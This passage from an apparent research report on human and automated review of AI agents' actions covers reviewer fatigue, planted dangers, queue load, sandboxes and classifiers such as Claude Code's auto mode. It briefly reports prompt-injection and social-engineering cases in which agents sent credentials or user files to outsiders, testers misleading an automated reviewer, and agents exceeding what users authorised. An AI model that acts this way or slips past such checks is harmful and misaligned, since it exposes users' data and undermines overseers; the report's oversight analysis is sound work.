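Sleep loss makes the vigilance decrement steeper, according to Klein and Feltmate. The usual way to measure sleepiness is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a key as soon as a timer appears. A response slower than half a second usually counts as a lapse. Losing even part of a night's sleep has a moderate to large effect on the results, and a three-minute version of the test can detect it. Reviewers on night shifts could take the test when they start work and again towards the end, which would take about as long as reviewing two requests. The test measures alertness rather than judgement, so a company would still need to compare the results with catch rates.

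In the airport study, Buser and colleagues found no evidence that screeners detect less in the early morning. The odds of detecting a planted threat were 18 percent higher between 4 and 6 a.m. than around midday, a difference well within chance. But screeners hardly ever worked after 8 p.m., and those at work at 4 a.m. had presumably just started, unlike a reviewer in the seventh hour of a night shift.

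The length of the shift also determines how many requests a person handles in a row. Ignoring breaks, each of the seven reviewers would handle about 114 requests in an eight-hour shift and about 171 in a 12-hour one. A rough reading of Anthropic's experiment is that reviewers catch 17 percent of dangers up to their 50th request and 5 percent after it. If so, they would catch about 10 percent over an eight-hour shift and 8.5 percent over a 12-hour one. Sleepiness and long hours would probably widen the gap.

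Both averages are low because most of either shift comes after the 50th request. If a break or a change of task restored a reviewer's attention, taking one after every 50 requests would keep her at 17 percent all day. That would take only two or three breaks and help more than cutting four hours from the shift. Anthropic's experiment didn't test breaks, so a company choosing between eight-hour and 12-hour shifts should test them first.

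### Breaks and rotation

In one version of the clock test, a 30-second break every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, according to Klein and Feltmate. If people watching agents live took the same breaks, they would be away for about a tenth of their time, and somebody else would have to cover for them.

There is less evidence that breaks improve detection when people work at their own pace. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a simulation with professional screeners, one group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and another worked for an hour without a break. Performance didn't fall in either group, though the group with breaks reported less distress. Chavaillaz and colleagues gave novices ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they chose, and found no difference in detection. Employers still have good reason to provide breaks for the sake of their staff.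 These experiments lasted about an hour, so they don't show what happens over a whole shift.

The airport study can't isolate the effect of rotation, because screeners in both groups moved to another position or took a break after each session. Rotation may have helped the 60-minute group do as well as it did.

### Remedies for rarity

Most attempts to help people detect rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including slowing searchers' responses and having them work in pairs, and only one raised detection of rare targets. In the one that worked, searchers were given a burst of displays with frequent targets and learned after each answer whether they were right. Afterward, they found more rare targets in the ordinary displays but also raised more false alarms.

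Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe many of the other attempts.

| Remedy | Result in search experiments |
|---|---|
| Showing searchers which areas they haven't looked at | No more thorough search and no smaller effect |
| Filming searchers | Better detection overall, but the effect of rarity remained |
| Showing half of each display at a time | No smaller effect |
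| Making searchers wait before they answer | The effect remained |
| Having two people search | Mixed results |
| Asking which item looks most like a target | Eliminated the effect, but picks out an item in every harmless display |
| Adding a second question, whether that item really is a target | The effect returned |

Adding a second reviewer would be expensive, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. If two people decided separately on every request in the example fleet, the load would double to ten hours of work per hour. By the Erlang C formula, the company would need 13 people on duty instead of seven to keep the share of requests that wait about the same, which would cost about $3.1 million more a year. Two reviewers who each caught 14 percent of dangers would together catch about 26 percent if their misses were independent, and probably fewer if they overlooked the same requests.

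Planting known dangers among the cases has the best record of helping reviewers catch rare ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. The experimenters added either 50 displays that all contained a T or a burst of displays of which half did, and gave feedback on each added display. With these additions, students found significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. The students also took 2.99 seconds on average to answer that there was no T, compared with 2.76 without the additions, which suggests that they searched more thoroughly.

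In later experiments, students searched for both Ts and Os, and planted targets helped mainly with the letter planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the students' attention went to shapes like the planted ones, while the number of items they inspected and their criterion stayed the same. A company that plants only requests to delete databases may therefore train its reviewers to notice deletions but do little to help them notice a request to email customer records to a stranger. The planted requests should cover every kind of harm the company worries about, and should change over time.

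Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, the system Buser and colleagues used to measure detection. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the system shows a message when a screener finds a planted threat, misses one, or raises an alarm over a bag without one. Becker and colleagues note that airports have used it mainly to train and monitor staff, and that it may also help screeners find real threats.

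Planted items don't always improve on an organisation's existing checks. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. A good score on planted items also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch other threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners, while screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied missed about 14 percent of planted threats. The tests and airports were different, but an employer should occasionally send a dangerous request that looks nothing like the usual planted ones.

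### Feedback

Feedback can help or harm, depending on what people learn from it. Mackworth's watchers did better when they knew their results. But Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after every answer whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn from it how rare targets are. A message that an approved action finished without problems may have the same effect on a reviewer.

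Schwark and colleagues reversed this by falsely telling searchers that they had missed targets in some displays that contained none. The searchers then found more of the real targets. An employer that did this would lose its reviewers' trust as soon as they found out. Planting real examples of danger and reporting the results truthfully has a similar effect on what reviewers expect. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets help because they make targets seem more common, and not just because reviewers get feedback.

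The cost depends on how many requests a company plants. In the students' experiment, one display in six was planted. At that rate, the example fleet's reviewers would see 20 planted requests for every 100 real ones. This would add an hour of work every hour and require about one more post, at $520,000 a year. At the airport's rate of about one in 45, reviewers would see 54 planted requests a day, and the current seven posts could absorb the extra two percent of work. Nobody has tested which rate is enough for people who review agents.

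Even at the lower rate, the team would decide on about 375 planted requests a week, enough to estimate its catch rate to within about five percentage points. Reaching the same precision with real dangerous requests, at about seven a month, would take more than four years, and the company would never hear about some of those it missed. Estimates for individual reviewers would take longer than a week, since each of the 37 employees would see only about ten planted requests in that time. As in Anthropic's experiment, the software must ensure that approving a planted request never runs anything.

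## Can asking for more reviews make a system less safe?

A company might have its agents ask for approval more often so that fewer dangers are missed, but unless it also hires reviewers, the new requests take time and attention from the old ones. The example fleet's seven reviewers together do about five hours of reviewing each hour, which gives 100 requests three minutes each. If stricter rules doubled the requests to 200 and the reviewers stayed equally busy, each request would get 90 seconds, even a request to delete a customer database. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and notes that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

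Extra requests can still be worthwhile. A company that starts reviewing a risky kind of action will catch some dangers that used to go unreviewed, but its reviewers will miss more of the dangers in the actions they already reviewed. The system becomes less safe if the second effect is larger, which depends on how much danger the extra requests contain.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) measured this trade-off using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. Software scored each action for risk, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to a reviewer, and the others ran without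 review.

The reviewer was a formula. Its reliability, the probability of stopping a dangerous action, was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The simulated reviewer stops every dangerous action in its first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 50 percent at the 50th review and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

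| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when everything went to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 35 at the safest setting.

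These results show what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, and Turan is clear that the curve follows from the assumed fatigue function. The percentages are a poor guide to practice. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, compared with one request in 10,000 in the example fleet. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, which no person is, and never recovers, even after breaks.

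Fatigue alone would not produce the result, even in the simulation. If the software picked actions for review at random, the expected number of dangers caught would be the share of actions that are dangerous times the sum of the reviewer's reliability over all her reviews. Each additional review adds at least 0.2 to that sum, so the expected number would always be highest when she reviewed everything. Reviewing fewer actions helps only because the software leaves out actions that are less likely than average to be dangerous.

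The same formula gives a rough break-even point. An extra request early in the day pushes every later request back by one place. If the reviewer's reliability falls from 100 to 20 percent by the end of the day, the extra request raises the expected number of dangerous requests she misses later by 0.8 times the share of later requests that are dangerous. It is therefore worth reviewing only if its chance of being dangerous is at least 80 percent of the average for the requests after it. If the reviewer never reaches her capacity, an extra request doesn't make her miss more of the later ones, so any request with some chance of danger is worth sending. A company should find out whether its reviewers are past their capacity before it cuts requests to protect their attention.

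It also has to decide which requests are harmless, and people may disagree about that. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious one labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

Anyone able to drive up the number of requests could also exploit this weakness deliberately.

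### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Even a reviewer who never tires has a reason to check less when the queue is long. Bartolucci and Vivo start from the chance that an AI system's output still contains an error after a person has reviewed it for a time r:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr).

The chance that an error remains is p₀ before review and never falls below p∞, however long the review lasts, because review can't catch every error. The reviewer's skill, κ, determines how fast the chance falls. Reviewers find the most errors in the first minutes and fewer in each further minute.

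If the example fleet's reviewers can in principle recognise every dangerous request, and catch 80 percent of them when they spend three minutes on each, then by this formula they would catch 55 percent at 90 seconds each. Of the fleet's 88 dangerous requests a year, they would refuse about 70 at three minutes and 48 at 90 seconds. Doubling the number of requests would therefore make the fleet safer only if the extra 876,000 a year included at least 39 dangerous ones, or about one in 22,000. Requests to delete data are probably dangerous that often, and requests to read ordinary files probably aren't.

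Hurried reviews can also create work, because the same team has to repair the errors it misses, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's example of the summary tool. If the fleet's reviewers cut a minute from every review, and one more request in 60 then led to an hour of repairs, they would save no time. Dangerous requests are too rare to have that effect, but ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong setting or a badly merged file, might be common enough. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the saving will look real if customers or another department do the repairs, because the reviewers' records won't include that work.

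The model also predicts how a sensible reviewer would divide her time. She glances at each output and estimates the chance that it contains an error. She checks it only if that chance is above

π* = θ ÷ (κ × K),

where K is the cost of a missed error and θ is the cost of her time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. If she does check, she stops once the remaining risk has fallen to π*. A longer queue raises θ, which raises the threshold. She then passes more outputs without checking them and spends less time on the rest.

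In a worked example, Bartolucci and Vivo kept the number of outputs the same but made risky ones more common. The risky outputs took longer to check and caused more repairs, so the queue grew, and the threshold for checking an output rose from a 10.6 percent chance of error to 32.9 percent. An output with a 30 percent chance of error would have got about half an hour of checking before the change and none after.

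This behaviour is rational only for the costs in the formula. If a missed error cost 100 times as much and her time cost the same, the threshold would be 100 times lower, so a reviewer should still check a request to delete a customer database when the queue is long. The danger is that if her employer measures the queue and nobody traces missed errors back to her, an error costs her little and it makes sense for her to check very little. Bartolucci and Vivo have no data on real reviewers, so how closely people follow the formula is unknown.

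Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, had reached a similar conclusion with a model of diagnosis. A provider runs imperfect tests on a customer, one after another, until she is sure enough of a diagnosis. Under certain conditions, she should settle for less certainty as the queue grows. When the queue is long enough, she should sometimes even choose a diagnosis that the test results make less likely. A reviewer who stops investigating early has to rely more on what requests are usually like, and since nearly all requests are harmless, she will usually approve.

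### Demand peaks when the agents are least reliable

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, risk and workload rise together, which is common in practice. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models an automated system that switches between a stable state and a degraded one, for instance because the cases it receives have changed. Software scores each case and sends the riskiest to human reviewers. In the degraded state, the same score means a higher chance of a costly error, so to keep its safety standard, a company has to send more cases to reviewers.

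Clever routing has a provable limit. If more cases must go to people, on average, than they can handle, the company has to break its safety standard or let the queue grow without end. The only ways to avoid this are to hire more reviewers or take on less work.

A company can satisfy that condition on average and still fall hours behind on reviews. Suppose a faulty update makes the example fleet send 300 requests an hour for two hours, once a week. The weekly average is only 102 an hour, and seven reviewers can handle 140. But by the end of the two hours, about 320 requests are waiting, and clearing them takes another eight hours. To keep up, the reviewers would have to work without a pause and spend at most 84 seconds on each request, during the two hours when the agents are most likely to be wrong.

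Wang and Rachev simulated ten cases arriving per minute and five reviewers who could each handle 1.2 per minute. They give the team's capacity as 7.5 per minute, although five times 1.2 is six; both figures are below the arrival rate. A rule that responded only to queue length had a severe-error rate of 4.65 percent. A rule that also responded to the state of the system reduced this to 2.54 percent, at a total cost about 4 percent lower. A fixed threshold had a rate of 40.85 percent, but it is a weak basis for comparison because it left the reviewers almost idle.

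Their advice for the degraded state is to send many more cases to human reviewers. It depends on their assumption, which they name as a limitation, that reviewers are always right and never tire. If reviewers tire as Turan assumes, the extra cases could wear them out before the worst cases arrive. A company would be safer if it also paused some agents or called in more reviewers. Waymo did something similar when it suspended rides during the San Francisco blackout, though by then requests had been far above normal for almost an hour.

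### What load does to real decisions

Field studies support one part of the theory, that people judge differently when they have less time or more work. The most relevant study is about approvals. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 US patent examiners through almost 1.16 million applications. The patent office expects examiners to work faster with each promotion. A grade 7 examiner gets 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence, and a grade 14 examiner gets 23.4.

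As patent examiners rose from grade 7 to grade 14 and their time per application roughly halved, the share of applications they granted increased by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis treated years of experience. The average grant rate for all applications was 68 percent. Promoted examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time to justify. The patents they granted were less likely to win approval in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. This suggests that many of the additional grants were mistakes.

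The design is strong because it compares each examiner with herself over time, and supervisors assign applications mostly at random within a technical field. Promotion also brings higher pay and, at the top grades, the power to sign off decisions alone, which could explain part of the effect. But 6.6 of the 10.3 points in the lower estimate appeared before examiners gained any such power, and pay rises within a grade brought no similar jump.

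A patent examiner who can't give a reason for rejection has to grant the patent, which makes approval the easy decision. Permission prompts have much the same bias. A reviewer can approve with a click, but to refuse she needs a reason, and she may then have to deal with an agent that can't finish its work.

However, busy people don't always say yes more often. *Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) used medical records and logs of computer use to study emergency physicians. For the same kind of patient, the same physician admitted 28 percent more patients to hospital when their cognitive load was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth. Busy physicians also ordered more tests, but a larger share were common tests and a smaller share were rarer, targeted ones. Admitting a patient is presumably the cautious choice. Both studies fit the idea that people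 under load fall back on whichever decision takes the least thought. If that is right, a company could put a Hold button next to Approve, and overloaded reviewers would delay more harmless work but let fewer dangerous requests through.

The clearest sign of a threshold comes from German hospitals. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, analysed 82,280 patients with six high-risk conditions, such as stroke and pneumonia, in 256 departments of 83 hospitals. They compared patients' chances of dying in their first week with how full the department had been since they arrived. Occupancy made no discernible difference up to 92.5 percent, but above that deaths rose steeply. About 17 percent of patients experienced such crowding, and it accounted for one in seven deaths among them, or 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the whole sample.

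Kuntz and colleagues attribute the threshold to the limits of a hospital's reserves. Managers first use spare beds, overtime and agency staff, and cancel planned operations, while doctors and nurses work harder and put the sickest patients first. Once these reserves run out, staff cut corners even with very ill patients, and stress impairs their memory and attention. This account is plausible, but the hospital records contain occupancy and deaths, not what the staff did.

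The studies of nurse staffing found a steady slope rather than a threshold. Part of the difference may come from the method. Kuntz and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at one point, and a curve that steepens gradually could produce a similar result. They also had to use each department's fullest night as its capacity. Their 92.5 percent figure is a share of beds, and companies should not treat it as a safe level of utilisation for reviewers. If reviewers were that busy, the example fleet's requests would often wait a long time.

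The way harm rises with workload still affects what staffing a company should buy. If harm rises only above a threshold, extra staff are useful only on the busiest days. Kuntz and colleagues calculate that staff who come in only on those days would prevent as many deaths as a permanently larger team, at 43 percent lower cost. If harm rises steadily, those savings disappear, because having fewer staff does some harm at every hour.

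Evidence on people who review agents is thinner. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked how often reviewers accepted code written by AI agents. Over time, 241 reviewers of Copilot's code raised their approval rate by 9.1 percentage points, and 95 reviewers of Devin's raised theirs by 3.8. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65 percent approved more and 35 percent approved less. Better code could explain rising approval, but reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which favours habit as the explanation. These changes built up with experience, so they don't show how a busy hour affects a reviewer.

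### Can reviewers have too little to do?

A company might also cut review requests too far, because long periods with little to review also harm attention. Kuntz and colleagues cite a study of waiters by Tan and Netessine, in which a higher workload did not always reduce performance and a restaurant could increase its revenue by cutting staff.

People may also fail to use the extra time a short queue gives them. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* describes a laboratory test of a diagnosis model like Alizamir and colleagues'. Participants adjusted too little to congestion, gathering too little information when the queue was short and too much when it was long. Their accuracy was lower and their delays were longer than under the best policy. The result also counts against the strongest form of Bartolucci and Vivo's prediction, since real people may cut their checking less under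 pressure than a perfectly rational reviewer would.

These findings are a good reason to keep reviewers occupied, but not with more harmless requests, which would teach them to expect requests to be safe. If better rules cut the example fleet's requests from 100 an hour to 25 without leaving out any dangerous ones, seven reviewers would be busy only 18 percent of the time, which could well make them less alert. But one request in 2,500 would be dangerous instead of one in 10,000, and people find targets more easily when they are less rare. The company could put three reviewers on duty instead of seven, or keep more and give them planted dangers and follow-up checks.

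*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends keeping some decisions for people even if software could make them, so that reviewers stay engaged and skilled. Since these decisions also take attention, a company should choose ones that give reviewers practice at recognizing the dangers it worries about. For example, deciding whether an old database is still in use is good practice for a reviewer who may later see a request to delete the wrong one.

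### An experiment that would measure the curve

None of these studies varied how many of an agent's actions went to review, so none shows that reviewing more actions can let more dangerous ones through. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which refusals fell as prompts accumulated, didn't vary that number either. Turan proposes a study with human reviewers as the next step and believes it would produce the first measured fatigue curve for this work.

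A company could test whether more reviews make a system less safe by using recorded actions in a test environment. It would plant dangerous actions in a stream of 200 an hour and have software score every action for risk. A team of seven would review every action in some shifts, and only the riskiest half, quarter or eighth in others. The company would assign these settings to shifts at random, so that it could compare the same people at each one. It would then measure the share of all planted dangers that somebody stopped. Dangers that the software never sent to a person would count as missed, because reviewers who saw only the riskiest eighth might refuse nearly every danger among them and still leave the system less safe.

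Sending reviewers fewer actions also makes dangerous ones a larger share of what they see, so the company would need to vary the number of planted dangers separately. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether reviewers did better because they had more time or because they saw dangerous actions more often. For dangers taken from past incidents, where the right answer may be unclear, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests first working out the answer with ample time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under a normal load.

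The company would need about 385 planted dangers at each setting to have an 80 percent chance of telling a result of 60 percent from one of 50 percent. If one in every 50 actions is a planted danger, that takes 12 eight-hour shifts per setting. Four settings would take about 2,700 hours of reviewers' time and cost about $160,000, less than a third of one post's annual cost. A careful study would need more shifts, because reviewers differ and some shifts are harder than others.

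The company should also record how long each review took and how many the reviewer had already done. A reviewer who misses dangers because she is rushed should improve as soon as the queue clears, while one who is tired may improve only after a break. Adding reviewers would help the rushed reviewer, and shorter shifts might help the tired one.

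## How much of the reviewing can software do?

Software can handle most approval requests, though the ones it leaves to people are probably the hardest. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by coding agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that an agent cannot reach beyond, and needed no decision. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

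### Limits on what an agent can touch

The sandbox accounted for most of the reduction in human reviewing in that snapshot. An agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, so nobody has to check whether its commands would. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission prompts fell by 84 percent when Claude Code ran in a sandbox that let it write inside its workspace but blocked the network by default. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes a similar arrangement in another coding tool, and the code editor Zed also confines its agent by default. If the example fleet's requests fell by as much, to 16 an hour, two reviewers on duty could handle them instead of seven.

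Limits on an agent's access can also stop harm that a reviewer would approve. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it, among routine steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instruction came from the user, a reviewer who compared the action with the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong. Blocking outgoing traffic or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the transfer.

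But a sandbox has to allow some outside connections. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox had to allow. The isolation also hid the agent from customers' security software, so a company that relies on a sandbox may find it harder to see what its agents are doing.

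Permission limits that are too tight create work for people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested software that picks an agent's permissions for each task. In 11 or 21 percent of tasks, depending on the model behind it, the software removed a permission the agent needed. Each of those tasks would fail or lead to a request to a person.

### Sorting by harm and reversibility

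AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read data without approval, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should determine each request's final risk rating, because an attacker's text could cause a language model to rate a dangerous request as harmless.

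But fixed rules can't express much of what companies care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with the tool's built-in permission controls. A classifier estimated that the controls could enforce 16.6 percent of the instructions, and human labels suggest that this is too high. A rule can block a named command, but it can't inspect content, which an instruction like "never commit secrets" requires. A simple rule also can't distinguish an empty storage volume from one that holds three months of bookings, so it has to send both deletions to a person.

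AWS also allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer approves a narrow pattern once and later matching requests go ahead. She can do this during office hours, with time to investigate, which is cheaper than having a colleague approve the same command every night. AWS advises tying each approval to a specific command or resource, making it revocable, and either excluding the riskiest actions or having someone reconfirm them periodically.

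Actions that are easy to undo need less review beforehand, but undoing them can be harder than it looks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on benchmark questions. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't reverse a payment, and the agent may pay twice. A company should probably test reversing an action before classifying it as reversible.

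### Approving plans and checking samples

A reviewer can approve an agent's plan once and leave the steps to the agent. People reject plans far more often than single prompts, which suggests that they read the plans. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the original error came early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through. But only 37 of the 95 original errors arose while agents were setting the scope or deciding what to do, so a person who reviewed the plans could have caught at most about two in five. Most of the others arose as agents carried out the work or interpreted the results. For example, an agent with a sensible plan to free disk space can still pick the wrong volume.

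Plans also take longer to read. If each agent in the example fleet submitted a plan every eight hours instead of a request every two, and each plan took ten minutes to review, the reviewers' workload would fall by only about a sixth.

Reviewing a sample of actions afterwards costs little, but it misses most rare dangers. A random 5 percent of the fleet's requests would be 120 a day, which would take six hours to review. The sample would include about four of the 88 dangerous requests the fleet makes in a year, and reviewers would see them only after the harm was done. A sample weighted towards deletions and payments would find more.

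Sampling is a better way to measure how well software reviews. If people checked 30,000 of the software's approvals, chosen at random, and found no dangerous ones, the company could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 approvals were dangerous, provided the people had missed none in the sample. At three minutes each, the checks would take 1,500 hours and cost about $89,000.

### Claude Code's auto mode

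Claude Code's auto mode is the automated reviewer with the most published detail. It lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because version control records the changes. Most other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. Users can write narrow rules that let some actions skip the classifier.

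The classifier first applies a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step, and that second answer is final. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user what to do. If no user is available, it ends the run, which is safe but leaves the work unfinished until someone returns.

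In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, based on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found many more misses when auto mode was tested on deliberately ambiguous cases.

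The fast filter alone missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Anthropic therefore accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions. The table applies both sets of rates to the example fleet, assuming that every request is for approval and that one in 10,000 is dangerous.

| Who decides | Requests that reach people | Dangerous share of those | Dangerous requests a year that no person sees |
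|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 100 an hour | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| The fast filter passes its flags to people | 8.5 an hour | 1 in 900 | 6 |
| The full classifier passes its blocks to people | 10 a day | 1 in 49 | 15 |

The fast filter misses fewer dangers than the full classifier. But if people decided on everything the filter flags, they would have to refuse 89 percent of the dangers they saw just to match the full classifier with no one overturning its blocks. Even the airport screeners, who caught about 86 percent of planted threats, would have fallen short.

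A company should be careful about letting reviewers overturn a classifier's blocks, because the blocks give no protection if a tired reviewer approves whatever was stopped. Auto mode now has a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that it is designed never to approve. The user can run one only by leaving auto mode or typing the command personally.

### Auto mode and manual approval in real use

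In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode sessions and manually approved ones from May and June. A model graded the harm in sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones.

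These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions and one in 30 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be more common under auto mode, at 0.08 percent of sessions, compared with 0.06 percent of manual sessions. These flag rates are hypothetical, but auto mode sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives them more chances to be flagged.

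Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work on production systems, where mistakes do more damage. Companies with the most sensitive data are probably less likely to share it, so the opt-in accounts may not represent them.

The comparison agrees with Anthropic's experiment on paid testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than the software did. Together they make it likely that auto mode is safer than a person who approves requests out of habit. They are much weaker evidence about how auto mode compares with a rested reviewer who spends three minutes on each request.

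Auto mode has nevertheless spread quickly. By November 12, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted sessions with no user present still start in manual mode, so a company that runs agents overnight has to turn auto mode on. Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense if the review is careful, and a company could also have the classifier check those changes.

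### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's automated reviewer denied 90.3 percent of the overeager actions in Trębacz and colleagues' tests. The figure for Anthropic's auto mode was 83 percent. These figures don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

The two designs differ in what the reviewer sees. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that reads the agent's visible messages and command results, and can look things up but not change anything. It could therefore check what is on a storage volume before allowing a deletion, but a misleading message could also influence it. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled it into approving commands, and warn that it sees only actions for which the agent asks to leave the sandbox.

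Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test both products against instructions hidden in web pages and other content. Attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 6 percent with the automated reviewer, so the reviewer stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded without it, so this test shows little about what auto mode adds. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

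### Agents that know when they are wrong

Software can also use an agent's confidence to decide which work people review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence score. Verdicts with confidence below a chosen score would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand.

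The reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of verdicts that nobody reviews, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90 percent. They chose each agent's cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. But to meet the target of 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence scores better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. By the formula above, about 84 percent of its unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4.

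If the example fleet had to send the same shares of its requests to people, it would need four reviewers on duty for GPT-5.4 and three for Sonnet 5 to keep the share of those requests that wait below one third. The extra reviewer would make GPT-5.4 cost $520,000 a year more to oversee, even though the two agents would be tied in an accuracy table.

The exact gap is less certain than the figures make it look. Both agents overshot the target because Chatrath and colleagues built in a safety margin and each agent used only a limited set of confidence scores. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used just five scores, and the only cut-off that met the target sent every case to a person.

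No clinician reviewed the cases, so the 90 percent accuracy for reviewers is an assumption. It may be too high, because the cases an agent is unsure about may be harder for people too. At its chosen cut-off, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target if reviewers got 68 percent of their cases right, while GPT-5.4 would need them to get 81 percent right. An agent that is better at picking which cases to refer therefore also leaves more room for human error.

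### What filtering does to the human job

A filter that removes 90 percent of requests removes less than 90 percent of the work, because the requests that remain take longer. Suppose that 90 of the example fleet's 100 hourly requests take two minutes each and the other ten take 12, which still averages three. If software settles all the two-minute requests, the reviewers' workload falls from five hours of work per hour to two. A manager who still assumed three minutes per request would expect half an hour of work and might keep two people on duty, who would never catch up. The team would need four people on duty for fewer than a third of requests to wait.

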